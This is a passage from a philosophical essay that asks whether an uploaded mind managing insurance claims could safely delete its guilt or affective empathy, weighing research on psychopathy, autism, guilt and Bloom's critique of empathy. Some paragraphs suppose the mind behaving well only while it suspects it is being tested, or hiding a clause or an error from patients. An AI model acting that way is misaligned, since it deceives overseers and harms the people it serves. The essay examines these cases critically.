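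In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) gave four tests to 811 prisoners. Men with higher Factor 1 scores did slightly better on verbal tests, such as listing words that begin with a given letter or explaining proverbs. This advantage was associated with charm and deceit, not with callousness or lack of remorse. No psychopathic trait reliably predicted performance on a puzzle in which the men planned moves to build a tower.

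Puzzles are an imperfect test of Kennett's claim. Someone may plan his moves well for ten minutes and still keep changing his career plans. Most of these tasks also involve little emotion, and the meta-analysis suggests that psychopaths might do worse on tasks that involve more.

Maibom and Kennett are probably right about many of the psychopaths in prison, but they have little evidence that people who are only cold are irrational. *On Rational Amoralists* argues more generally that describing amoral people as irrational either doesn't fit the evidence or is conceptually problematic. The finding that Factor 1 traits add little to the risk of violence gives rationalists some support. If cold people with good self-control mostly behave tolerably, reason may be restraining them, though they may also just want to stay out of prison.

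### Kennett's argument from autism

The rationalist case would be stronger if there were people who have little empathy but are still conscientious. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) thinks that some autistic people fit this description. Clinicians have often described both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet autistic people are not amoral, and many care a great deal about following rules. Kennett infers that a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral. She argues that autistic people have, and psychopaths lack, "reverence for reason", a concern to do what there is good reason to do.

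Kennett's examples include two autistic people, Temple Grandin and Jim Sinclair. Grandin described a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behave, which she replayed to predict what someone would do next. Sinclair described meeting a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that some response would help, but did not know which. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair worked out the right thing to do without the usual help from empathy, and then did it because it was right.

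Bollard objects that Sinclair may have wanted to fit in by doing what people usually do when somebody cries, or may have been moved by the tears and wanted to comfort the person. Grandin's videotapes may show only that she wanted to make other people less confusing. Kennett's argument depends on both of them having acted from duty, and we can't tell from their accounts whether they did.

Bollard also argues that autism mainly affects cognitive empathy. Sinclair described the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring". In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough to notice, they reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another experiment, autistic participants had trouble telling from photographs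 what people were feeling, but had normal emotional responses once the researchers told them.

Bollard's contrast with psychopaths, who supposedly understand everyone and care about nobody, is too simple. Song and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits also do worse at inferring what others think and feel. The evidence about autism is disputed as well. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that it is far from clear that autistic people lack the empathy that matters for morality. It adds that non-autistic people often fail to empathise with autistic people, so some of the misunderstanding may be mutual.

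If these critics are right, autism is nearly the reverse of the manager's edit. Autistic people may find it hard to read others and still care about them, whereas the manager would read others well and might not care. The conscientiousness of autistic people therefore cannot show that reason makes up for lost compassion. A follower of Hume could add that a strong attachment to rules is itself a calm passion. An edit that removed only the moral emotions might leave such an attachment in place, which could restrain the manager quite well. Premise 2 would then be false, but for a reason sentimentalists could accept.

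The manager would also have to notice when its principles apply. Bollard cites the Kant scholar Barbara Herman, who argues that people apply Kant's test to a plan only after they notice that something about it is morally questionable. Affective empathy often alerts them. Without it, the manager would need a deliberate method, as Grandin did, such as checking every new contract for people it would leave worse off. A mind that does a year's thinking in one working day could make time for this much more easily than a human official.

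### The rational amoralist

If the manager carried out this search, found the twenty dialysis patients, agreed that it ought not to sign and signed anyway, it would be a rational amoralist, someone who reasons faultlessly and understands morality but does not care about it. Philosophers such as David Brink have used the amoralist to argue against the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it.

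Many rationalists reply that an amoralist does not really judge the contract wrong, and that by "wrong" it means only what other people call wrong. This is hard to test because, as Wonderly notes, the two sides disagree about how to identify a moral judgement without first checking whether it motivates the person who makes it. The patients would die whichever side is right.

Kennett and Matthews reply more boldly that rational amoralists probably do not exist. To pursue aims over many years, people have to step back from their desires, ask whether those desires give them good reasons, and stick to the answer. Kennett and Matthews argue that the same abilities make people responsive to moral claims. Children begin to develop these abilities at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions, and psychopaths seem to be weak at both.

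But abilities that develop together can later be lost separately. Children learn to walk and talk at roughly the same age, and an adult can lose either ability and keep the other. The manager's edit would be an attempt to separate things that normally go together, so how they develop in children is weak evidence of whether it would succeed.

It is also hard to say what mistake the amoralist makes. The philosopher Matthew Talbert, writing about whether psychopaths deserve blame, thinks a psychopath can treat the pleasure of owning your property as a reason to take it, and judge that the effect on you is no reason not to. Kennett could reply that such a person has not reflected enough, but someone might reflect for years on whether other people's losses matter and conclude that they don't. That conclusion is repugnant, but nobody has shown that it must rest on a reasoning error.

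### Telling the philanthropist from the amoralist

A manager who plans well but has no moral emotions could do good or harm, depending on their principles. Kant remarks that cold blood makes a villain "far more dangerous". Self-control and calm reflection help people act on whatever principles they have, so an edit that preserved these traits would help unprincipled managers as well as principled ones.

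Much would therefore depend on why the manager behaved well before the edit. If it read the rules twice because it was committed to treating patients fairly, the commitment might survive. If it did so only because it pitied widows or dreaded feeling guilty, it would have no reason left beyond habit and self-interest. Most people probably have a mixture of these motives and find it hard to tell how much each contributes. Kant doubted that anyone could be certain his motives were pure in even a single action. He thought many people who have led blameless lives may only have been lucky enough to escape temptation.

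An upload could edit a copy of itself and watch what the copy did, rather than rely on introspection. Routine compensation claims would reveal little, since a philanthropist would pay them from duty and an amoralist might pay them to avoid lawsuits, as Kant's merchant charges fair prices out of self-interest. A more informative test would offer the copy a large gain from a harm that nobody could trace, in a situation where its old habits gave no guidance. Testers could also show the copy that a practice it had thought harmless breaks a principle it accepts. A philanthropist would change the practice even if this was expensive, while an amoralist might admit the conflict and continue the practice.

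However, an amoralist that planned well would be hard to catch. If it suspected a test, it would have good reason to act like a philanthropist until the test was over. A copy would also remember everything the manager knew when the engineers made it, including any tests the manager had helped design. The engineers would therefore have to keep the tests secret from the manager. They would also have to run them for a long time, because a copy that turned down a bribe in its first week might accept one after fifty years of its own time.

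Psychologists could also test premise 2 by following adults who are callous but have good self-control and steady plans, in jobs where they could harm strangers with little risk of discovery. If these adults behaved as well as their colleagues, the premise would look doubtful, at least for an upload that had deleted affective empathy and compassion. If they behaved well only when an auditor was likely to check, their restraint would depend on outside oversight, which might not restrain a very powerful upload.

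## What guilt does and whether a good agent needs it

The insurer's manager wants to delete only its guilt, but the prisoners and patients studied so far differ from other people in much more than guilt. Research on guilt itself is therefore a better guide to what the manager would lose.

### Deterrence, repair and promises

Guilt can affect what people do before and after a wrong, and whether others trust them. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, list the behaviour that psychologists have linked to guilt. People who expect to feel guilty break fewer rules. People who already feel guilty apologise, give presents, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves. When others see that someone feels guilty, they punish less and forgive more.

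Anticipated guilt deters people from cheating because, as Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains, emotions such as guilt make people feel distant bad consequences now, including some that a purely rational calculation would have left out. This can also help the person who feels it. Suppose two hunters agree to go after a stag, which neither can catch alone, and one of them spots a hare. If the thought of letting his partner down keeps him at his post, both eat better than if he had chased the hare.

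Guilt can also make promises credible. Suppose the manager asks a hospital to hire thirty dialysis nurses now, in return for a generous contract next year. Once the hospital has hired them, the manager could save money by offering less. A hospital that foresees this will not hire the nurses, and both sides miss out on an agreement that would have benefited them. But if the hospital knows the manager would feel terrible about breaking its word, it can safely hire them.

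The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in the 1980s. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he observed that a blush may embarrass a liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. In a book the following year, he argued that moral emotions evolved as honest signals that a person intends to cooperate.

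The signal works only if guilt is hard to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor note that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression, so people can fake it to some extent. An upload could in principle let the hospital inspect its settings, but this wouldn't reassure anyone for long if the upload could switch its guilt off at will.

Some economists think people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing the expectations they had raised. Others think people simply like to keep their word. If the second group is right, a manager without guilt might still honour its contracts.

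### When repair pays

A simple example separates repair that guilt causes from repair that self-interest would cause anyway. The insurer and a hospital deal with each other in rounds. Each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The insurer accidentally breaks the agreement, and the hospital stops cooperating. The manager can restore cooperation by spending 2 on compensation. If it doesn't, both sides defect from then on.

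Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The expected number of further rounds is

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

Cooperation is worth 2 more per round than defection, so repair brings in 2*d*/(1 − *d*) on average. Repair costs 2, so a manager without guilt that cares only about the insurer's earnings will pay for it if *d* is above one half. If the manager expects to deal with a hospital for years, *d* might be 0.9, and repair would bring in 18. If *d* is 0.2, repair would bring in only 0.5, and the manager would not compensate the hospital.

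Now suppose the manager would also feel guilty if it left the damage unrepaired, and that avoiding this feeling is worth *g* to it. It will repair the damage if 2d/(1 − d) + g is greater than 2. When *d* is 0.2, any *g* above 1.5 is enough. If *g* is above 2, the manager will make amends even to someone it will never deal with again.

Rosenstock and O'Connor studied how such a disposition could evolve. Their simulated players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and occasionally make the wrong move by accident. The payoffs differ slightly from those above. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. "Grim triggers" cooperate until their partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the interaction. Guilt-prone players do the same, except that they apologise for their own defections and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers always defect and always apologise.

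Guilt-prone players could compete successfully under many conditions. They did best when interactions were long and guilt was hard to fake. Making each apology reduce a player's payoff could also help them, because an honest player apologises occasionally and returns to a long period of cooperation, while a faker has to apologise repeatedly. When fakers' apologies succeeded 95% of the time, guilt-proneness was most likely to spread if the reduction was 0.4, where a round of mutual cooperation earned 2. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. When fakers were easier to spot than that, the reduction only held honest players back.

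These models show how guilt can benefit the person who feels it. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, O'Connor draws the same conclusion from work on reciprocity and punishment, where guilt helps people by keeping them out of trouble with partners who can retaliate. But Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that an organism can behave altruistically without feeling guilty, and their guilt-prone players are only rules for choosing moves, which the manager could follow by calculation.

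The manager would follow them with the hospital, but it would have much less reason to do so with the widow whose husband died after it misread the rules, because she will probably never deal with the insurer again. Without guilt, the manager might become less reliable mainly towards people who cannot help or harm it, unless something else in its mind made it care about them.

### Evidence that guilt changes behaviour

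People who are prone to guilt commit fewer offences. *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (Spruit and colleagues, 2016) pooled 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.278 between guilt and delinquency, compared with −0.130 for shame. If the scores follow bell curves, about 59% of people with below-average guilt would be more delinquent than average, compared with about 41% of those with above-average guilt. The correlation for guilt is stronger than the −0.11 that Vachon and colleagues found between empathy and aggression, though delinquency covers theft and vandalism as well as violence.

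This is only a correlation. Guilt may prevent offences, or teenagers who offend repeatedly may get used to offending and stop feeling guilty. Strict but affectionate parents might also raise children who feel guilty easily and stay out of trouble for other reasons.

*Conscience and delinquency* (Walters, 2022) addresses part of this problem by pooling studies that followed children over time. Researchers had measured empathy, guilt or moral reasoning in late childhood or adolescence, then recorded delinquency several months to several years later. These components of conscience predicted less delinquency, with modest to moderate correlations. The correlations fell to weak or modest when the analysis controlled for earlier delinquency, but they were still unlikely to be due to chance. So guilt is not just a result of past good behaviour. However, the studies did not alter anyone's guilt, and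 something else, such as a change of friends, could still affect both guilt and later behaviour.

Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can make some people feel guilty and compare them with others. *The Relationship Between Guilt and Prosocial Behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments of this kind. In one, children took a reading test in groups of three and heard that their poor performance had hurt the group's result. In others, people recalled something they felt guilty about or imagined losing a car they had borrowed. People in the guilt groups behaved more helpfully than those in the comparison groups, by 0.24 standard deviations.

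Guilt increased helping more when people could help the person they had harmed (an effect size of 0.47) than when they could help someone else (0.12). Assuming bell-curve distributions, a randomly chosen guilty person would do more for the victim than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 63% of the time, and more for someone else about 53% of the time. This is good evidence that guilt causes people to make amends without making them much kinder in general.

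The effect of guilt may not last. Tang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who felt guilty gave more to their victim in the first round of a game but not in the second. Guilt can also make people withdraw. In a Canadian study of the tax Canada once imposed on Chinese immigrants, people who felt guiltier about the tax were less willing to increase their contact with the group it had harmed.

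Tang and colleagues also found that people's general tendency to feel guilty had a correlation of 0.36 with helpful behaviour. The correlation was 0.53 for compensating others but close to zero for protecting the environment. Most of these studies asked people to describe both their guilt and their good deeds, so someone who likes to seem conscientious would score high on both, and the true correlations are probably lower.

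*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on whether people avoid information that would make them feel guilty. In it, 7,978 people divided real money between themselves and strangers. Some were told how each choice would affect the other person, while others could find out for free if they wanted. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), 60% of the informed participants chose the generous option, compared with 41% of those who could avoid knowing.

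The experiment shows that information about harm makes people more generous. It is weaker evidence about guilt, because the researchers varied the information and not the feeling. Their interpretation has some support, since guilt-prone people responded more strongly to the information. Showing participants' choices to the others made little difference. In her summary, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho adds that an audience able to act on someone's reputation might have a much larger effect.

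If people stay ignorant to avoid guilt, a mind without guilt has one less reason to stay ignorant. The manager might currently avoid asking how many dialysis patients a contract would affect, because it would feel bad about the answer. After the edit it could ask without discomfort, but it would also find the answer easier to accept.

Training in moral reasoning may be a poor substitute for guilt. In *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2025) pooled trials that compared young offenders who had such training with others who did not. A typical programme had them discuss moral dilemmas in a group, often alongside lessons in social skills and controlling anger. It improved moral judgement by 0.39 standard deviations but reduced reoffending by a negligible 0.03.

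These results count against the view that better reasoning produces better conduct, but they don't refute it. Only two of the studies measured both outcomes, and young people with violent homes or poor impulse control may need more than a discussion group. The trials also cannot show that guilt would have worked better. Heynen and colleagues found no trial that had tried to increase young offenders' guilt or shame, and they cite earlier research in which moral judgement and cognitive empathy were more strongly linked to reoffending than guilt was.

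No experiment in these reviews permanently removed anyone's capacity for guilt. Making people feel guilty for half an hour leads them to compensate their victims, but this does not establish that adults who had felt guilt all their lives would stop compensating their victims if they lost the capacity for it.

### Harman's guilt-free morality

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argues in "Guilt-Free Morality" that a person can be moral without being disposed to feel guilt. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* (Anderson 2008) summarises his argument that some basically moral people may never have serious guilt feelings and yet consistently act well. Harman offers himself as an example. Guilt is painful, so if morality doesn't require it, people who can behave well without it have good reason to get rid of it.

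Anderson explains why this is hard to answer. Guilt seems to combine a judgement, such as "I should have paid that claim", with a painful feeling. If the judgement is correct, the manager could believe it and use it to decide what to do next without feeling the pain, which might only make its decisions worse.

The correlations allow for many people like Harman. On the bell-curve assumption, about four in ten people with below-average guilt would still be less delinquent than average. But Harman claims only that a person can be good without guilt. The manager needs to know whether an upload would be as safe without guilt as with it. Even if some people are good without guilt, that is no reason to remove it from every upload.

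Harman's own case is also hard to assess. Someone who seldom does anything seriously wrong has few occasions for serious guilt, and may not know how he would react if he did. He may also have formed his good habits as a child with the help of guilt that he later outgrew. A professor who misbehaves also has to answer to colleagues, students and a university, so guilt is only one of several restraints on him.

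Even so, Harman seems to be right that guilt is not necessary for morality. There may be no real person like Kant's cold philanthropist, but a mind that cares about other people and about fairness has a motive to act well even if it feels no guilt. An argument about what is possible cannot show whether this motive would be strong enough in a particular mind.

### Pereboom's regret and resolve

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has a different reason for giving up guilt. He doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame just for having done wrong. On his account, people who feel guilty suppose they deserve the pain, and if nobody deserves it, guilt is based on a mistake.

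Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, consider the objection that people without guilt would have no motive to improve and no way to mend a damaged relationship. They reply that such a person can still admit to acting immorally, feel deep sorrow about it and resolve to get rid of the tendency that led to it. In a later chapter, *The Stance of Moral Protest*, Pereboom uses "regret" for the painful response he thinks should replace guilt. Unlike guilt as he defines it, regret doesn't involve the thought that the pain is deserved.

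For example, the manager would still admit it had misread the rules about the heart operation, and it would still be painfully sorry. It would write to the widow, pay the claim and change how it checks its decisions. But it would not think it ought to suffer for what it had done.

This proposal supports the manager's edit less than it first seems to. If guilt means any painful feeling of having done wrong, Pereboom's regret is a kind of guilt, and the switch the engineers gave the manager would remove it too. Pereboom wants to change what people think about their pain, not to stop them from feeling it when they have hurt somebody.

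Some philosophers would say that regret is not enough. Carlsson writes in *Self-Blame and Moral Responsibility* that people typically consider self-blame, such as guilt or remorse, necessary for forgiveness. The widow might accept an apology from someone who blames himself and reject one from someone who says he regrets the outcome and has improved his procedures. Pereboom could answer that the second apology sounds hollow because it leaves out the sorrow. If the widow could tell that the manager grieved over what it had done, she might not care whether it also believed it deserved to feel that grief.

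An agent without guilt might also be less willing to accept punishment. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, the sacrifice involved in an apology helps to tell honest people from fakers, and someone who thinks he deserves to suffer will make that sacrifice willingly. A manager that felt only regret might resist a penalty that did nobody any good, but it could show that it was serious in more useful ways, such as paying compensation or letting an auditor review its other refusals. Pereboom's regret therefore seems able to do most of what guilt does, provided that it stays painful enough to compete with the pressure of the backlog.

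### What guilt costs

The manager's complaint about guilt is reasonable. A tenth of its time is 208 hours of thought in an eight-hour day, and it spends only some of that checking whether it made a mistake. Patients whose claims are waiting may get sicker in the meantime.

Much of this guilt may arise without any wrongdoing. Anderson discusses people who feel guilty about harm they caused despite acting sensibly and meaning well, harm done by a group they belong to, or surviving when others did not. The manager would often be in the first situation. With a limited budget, it has to refuse some treatments, and some patients who are refused treatment will die even if every refusal was correct.

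Anderson thinks such guilt can still be informative, because it may point to a failure that no individual can correct. If the manager feels guilty each time it correctly refuses a certain drug, the insurer's rules may be unfair and need changing. This is plausible, but guilt is a burdensome way to find out. The manager could instead count the patients who died after a correct refusal and send the figures to the people who write the rules.

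Guilt can also become an illness. Some people have scrupulosity, a constant fear of having done wrong that no amount of checking relieves. Tang and colleagues list obsessive-compulsive disorder, depression and persistent self-blame among the possible effects of chronic guilt. A scrupulous manager might reread the rules fifty times instead of twice, and if its mind ran fast, it could keep doing this for years of its own time before any human noticed. Anderson also mentions parents who feel guilty whenever their children miss out on something good. An insurer's manager could feel that way about everything it does, since there is always another patient to help.

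Other people can exploit guilt too. A hospital that knows how the manager feels about the heart operation might bring up the widow whenever it wants a higher price. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, players who fake remorse take advantage of guilt-prone players, who resume cooperating with anyone whose apology seems sincere. And because guilt is directed at the victim, the manager may spend money making up for one bad decision when that money would do more for patients it has never wronged.

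### Deleting guilt and keeping compassion

If the manager kept its compassion, that could replace guilt in the repair example. Suppose spending 2 on the widow is worth 10 to her, and the manager gives her welfare a quarter of the weight it gives the insurer's earnings. Repair is then worth 2.5 to the manager, more than the 2 it spends, even if it will never hear from her again.

But compassion would give her no special claim. If the same money would be worth 15 to a patient the manager had never harmed, a manager moved only by compassion would spend it on that patient. This may do more good at the time, but nobody the manager wrongs could count on it to put things right, and the hospital could not count on it to keep a promise once the money looked more useful elsewhere.

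Compassion alone is even less reliable at producing a confession. The widow would be more upset if she learned that a careless mistake had killed her husband, and the resulting lawsuit would take money from other patients, so a manager moved only by compassion might decide to say nothing. A manager who felt guilt would feel a strong pull to tell her the truth, which would let the insurer discover that its manager misreads the rules.

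Guilt also covers wrongs that cause little suffering or that seem to prevent it. Suppose the manager becomes convinced that it could save sixty patients by hiding a clause from twenty others. Compassion might lead it to hide the clause. Guilt would make it uneasy about deceiving the twenty, and would make it recheck its calculations if any of them died. Without that unease, a compassionate manager that had made an error could go on hurting people with a clear conscience. Removing guilt alone would therefore raise the risk of grave harm from misguided zeal more than from indifference, and would give the manager no new reason for malice.

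However, Gawronski and Ng reported that people with more compassion also tend to be more sensitive to moral norms, so a compassionate manager might keep its dislike of deceiving people. But the people in those studies presumably had guilt as well as compassion, so the finding cannot show which of the two made them more sensitive to norms.

Deleting guilt alone would probably be much less dangerous than deleting all the moral emotions. A manager with compassion, good self-control and a firm commitment to honesty might be nearly as safe without guilt as with it. Compassion alone would not be enough, because it would give the manager too little motivation to confess, keep inconvenient promises or doubt a harmful plan that the manager believes is kind. These failures matter more when the manager makes decisions for millions of people.

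The manager could solve most of its problem with a smaller edit. It could keep the unease that makes it read the rules twice and the pain that makes it correct a mistake, but have the pain fade once it has checked the file, paid what it owes and told the widow what happened. If the engineers don't know how to make so precise a change, they could limit how long the manager may spend on any one file and give a second reader the claims it keeps going back to. This would shorten the queue without changing the manager's guilt.

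## Empathy as a biased guide

The insurer's manager may have a better reason to delete its affective empathy than its guilt. Photographs of a sick child draw it towards paying for a two-million-dollar drug, although the same money would prevent forty strokes. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy misleads people this way all the time, and that anyone who wants to do good should stop relying on it. If he is right, deleting its empathy could make the manager less harmful.

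### The argument against empathy

In *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) argues only against affective empathy. He says in Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy* that he supports compassion, kindness and warmth, which some people call "empathy".

Bloom expanded the essay into a book in 2016. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, quote its main claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

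- Affective empathy makes people care more about whoever they feel it for.
- They feel it most readily for people who are nearby, familiar, appealing or like themselves, and for only one or two people at a time.
- It therefore draws help away from people who need it more, and from large groups.
- It can also make people violent towards anyone who threatens those they feel for.
- Compassion guided by reasoning can motivate people to help without these faults.
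- So people would, on balance, be better off without affective empathy.

The American Scholar's review of Bloom's *Against Empathy* repeats one of his examples. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, strangers sent the survivors millions of dollars' worth of gifts, but it is hard to feel the pain of the billions of people climate change will harm.

Prinz (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Against Empathy*. He adds that others can easily manipulate a person's empathy. Jurors recommend harsher sentences when victims are visibly upset and lighter ones when defendants show regret, although a victim who hides her feelings may have suffered just as much. He also cites brain scans in which white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group. Prinz doubts that people can overcome these biases, because he thinks empathy exists to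 align the feelings of two people close to each other. He hopes for the "extirpation" of empathy, and wants people to choose between aid projects by comparing costs and benefits with "empathetic blinders on".

Prinz would keep anger and guilt, which he thinks can respond to types of action, such as torture or fraud, whoever the victims are. Persson and Savulescu object that people can learn to be outraged by almost anything, including working on Sundays. To explain why fraud is wrong and Sunday work isn't, we have to mention the people fraud harms, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone who had never felt for such people would be very angry about fraud. Anger also wouldn't lead us to help a patient whose kidneys failed through bad luck, since nobody has wronged him.

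### Moving one child up the list

The best-known experiment on empathy and fairness gave people a task similar to the manager's job. In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had participants listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. They asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Everyone could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her, compared with about a third of the others.

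In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to better and worse tasks. Those who felt empathy for one of these people tended to favour that person, even though they agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. A manager might likewise approve the child's drug while believing that the money should have gone to preventing strokes.

Empathy seems to influence people much less when they have to pay for their generosity themselves. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* describes an experiment in which 474 people divided money between themselves and a stranger. Those who imagined the stranger's feelings felt more empathy but gave no more money. Prinz cites similar evidence that empathy promotes help only when helping requires little or no sacrifice. The participants who moved Sheri up the list lost nothing by doing so, and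 the manager is in much the same position because it spends the insurer's money. Empathy might therefore distort the manager's decisions more than it distorts charity donors' decisions.

Empathy can also make people accept being treated unfairly. In *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* (2026), it made participants more willing to accept unfair offers, especially participants who already tended to care about others' gains. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* (2026) reports that 27 people rated a 90-to-10 split as fairer, and felt less outraged by it, when the researchers had made them feel concern for the person responsible. A hospital's negotiator could exploit this by telling the manager about the hospital's struggling nurses before proposing a high price. If the manager accepted,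 patients would pay for it through higher premiums.

### One victim and many

The evidence that empathy favours a single victim over a crowd is weaker than Bloom's argument suggests. In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute towards saving either one sick child or eight. People offered considerably more for the one child when they had details such as a name and a picture, but identifying all eight children made essentially no difference. People also felt most distressed about the single identified child, which suggested that distress explained their generosity.

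When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the pictures nor the number of children made a reliable difference. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect*, had already found a small average effect across 41 studies (r = 0.05). If donations followed bell curves, someone who saw an identified victim would give more than someone who did not about 53% of the time. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these data, correcting for unpublished results, and estimated an effect close to zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that their statistical method can shrink real effects. A small effect may well exist, then, perhaps for particular kinds of appeal. Lee and Feeley found it mainly for single victims and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child.

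Stronger emotion does not always make people give more. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), details about one child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one of them, people were willing to donate less after reading a personal letter from bereaved parents than after reading a description of a hospital's work.

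The failed replication nevertheless supports Bloom's complaint about numbers. Participants could offer up to five dollars of an imagined payment towards a drug that would cost $500,000 whether it saved one child or eight. They offered about three dollars in both cases, which is only 38 cents per child when there were eight. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some extra generosity towards the eight, but participants didn't report more distress or compassion for them either. People also offered 0.24 standard deviations less when they learned that the children were Russian rather than American. The experiment therefore found stronger evidence that people favour their own group than that they favour a single victim.

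Removing empathy would not necessarily make anyone compare benefits correctly. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) repeated four older experiments on donors' biases with 1,403 Americans. The participants again preferred charities that helped their own nation, but they also avoided charities with high overheads and spread their money over several projects. Someone who feels nothing for the recipients can still make the last two mistakes. A manager without empathy might divide a stroke-prevention budget equally among ten clinics because that looks fair, even if one clinic prevents twice as many strokes per dollar as the others.

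Removing sympathy might also reduce help for one person without increasing it for anyone else. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught people that donors usually favour identifiable victims. These people then gave less to an identifiable victim but no more to anonymous victims, so total giving fell. A later replication attempt did not find the original preference for identifiable victims, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, so this result is shaky too. Still, the manager could stop favouring the child without preventing the forty strokes, because correcting a bias against the forty requires some concern for them.

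### Harming people on someone else's behalf

Bloom admits that empathy can act as a brake on violence, but he thinks it is just as often "the gas". Experiments give this claim limited support. Buffone and Poulin (2014), in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*, told 162 people about a stranger with money troubles who was competing with another stranger on a maths test. Participants chose how much painful hot sauce the competitor had to eat, supposedly for a study of how pain affects performance. The competitor had done nothing wrong, but a larger dose would presumably help the person in need win. Some participants who had been led to feel empathy gave the competitor more.

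The increase depended on which variants of two hormone-receptor genes a participant had and, for one gene, on whether the person in need seemed distressed. Findings like this, from small samples divided by single genes, have often failed to replicate. Farsides (2015) reviewed the experiments in detail and found "no compelling evidence" that empathy can lead to baseless aggression. Across many studies, more empathic people are slightly less aggressive.

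Persson and Savulescu think Bloom is wrong to treat empathy for victims as a cause of aggression. On their account, people attack a cruel person because they tend to repay harm with harm, and empathy for the victim only makes them angrier. Empathy for the offender would calm them, as it calmed the participants who saw the 90 to 10 split. In *When the killing has been done*, a study of how people judge killings in moral dilemmas, more empathic and altruistic people felt worse about the killers but did not want to punish them more severely.

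Bloom's worry still applies to someone who can easily act on anger. Suppose the manager learns that a hospital chain has been billing dying patients for tests they never had. It might be so upset on their behalf that it cancels all the chain's contracts overnight, and thousands of other patients lose their doctors. Without affective empathy, it might only recover the money and report the fraud, provided it still cared what happened to both groups of patients.

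### Compassion without shared distress

Bloom calls his alternative "rational compassion", in which compassionate people use reasoning to work out whose lives they can improve most and how. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes his description of compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". He says it is odd to speak of empathising with millions of malaria victims but normal to feel compassion for them. Compassion is also less exhausting than empathy. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, Bloom thinks the best doctors and therapists do not share their patients' suffering, because doing so leads to burnout.

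Training studies by the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki support the distinction. In one, published in 2014, volunteers first practised sharing other people's suffering, after which videos of people in distress upset them more. They then practised compassion by directing kind wishes at themselves and others. The compassion training reversed the rise in unpleasant feelings and increased pleasant ones, even though the videos were just as sad. The two kinds of training also changed activity in different brain networks.

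The volunteers could still feel other people's distress after the compassion training, however. The study shows that people can increase one feeling without the other, but not that compassion would survive if someone deleted affective empathy. Some animal research suggests that it might not. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* (2026) describes a brain circuit in rodents that turns shared distress into caregiving. When a rodent sees a familiar companion in pain, it enters a similar state. The hormone vasopressin then acts on cells in the amygdala, which activate a region involved in reward, and the animal starts to groom its companion and lick the injury. If human compassion depended on a circuit like this, deleting shared distress would remove its trigger. But adults can care about people whose distress they have never witnessed, so human compassion probably has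 other sources too.

Compassion may have the same biases as empathy. Batson usually studied empathic concern, which he defines to include sympathy, compassion and tenderness (National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, 2009). So the participants who moved Sheri up the list may have felt the emotion that Bloom recommends. Poulin said in the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) that the feeling behind the hot-sauce result was "empathic concern, or compassion". The experiments that seem to support deleting affective empathy are therefore partly evidence against compassion, and an upload that deleted only shared distress might still favour the child in the photographs.

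Prinz's partial answer is to prefer what he calls concern, a feeling that arises from believing somebody is in need rather than from catching that person's emotion. If you see an addict enjoying a dose of heroin, empathy might make you share the pleasure, while concern would make you worry. Concern can also extend to whole groups, because a belief about need can cover a million people as easily as one. This seems right, but people still tend to feel more concern about needs they can picture. Bloom could reply that this is why compassion needs reasoning to guide it. But reasoning could then guide affective empathy too, so the case for deleting affective empathy would depend on it being much harder to guide than compassion.

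### Directing empathy

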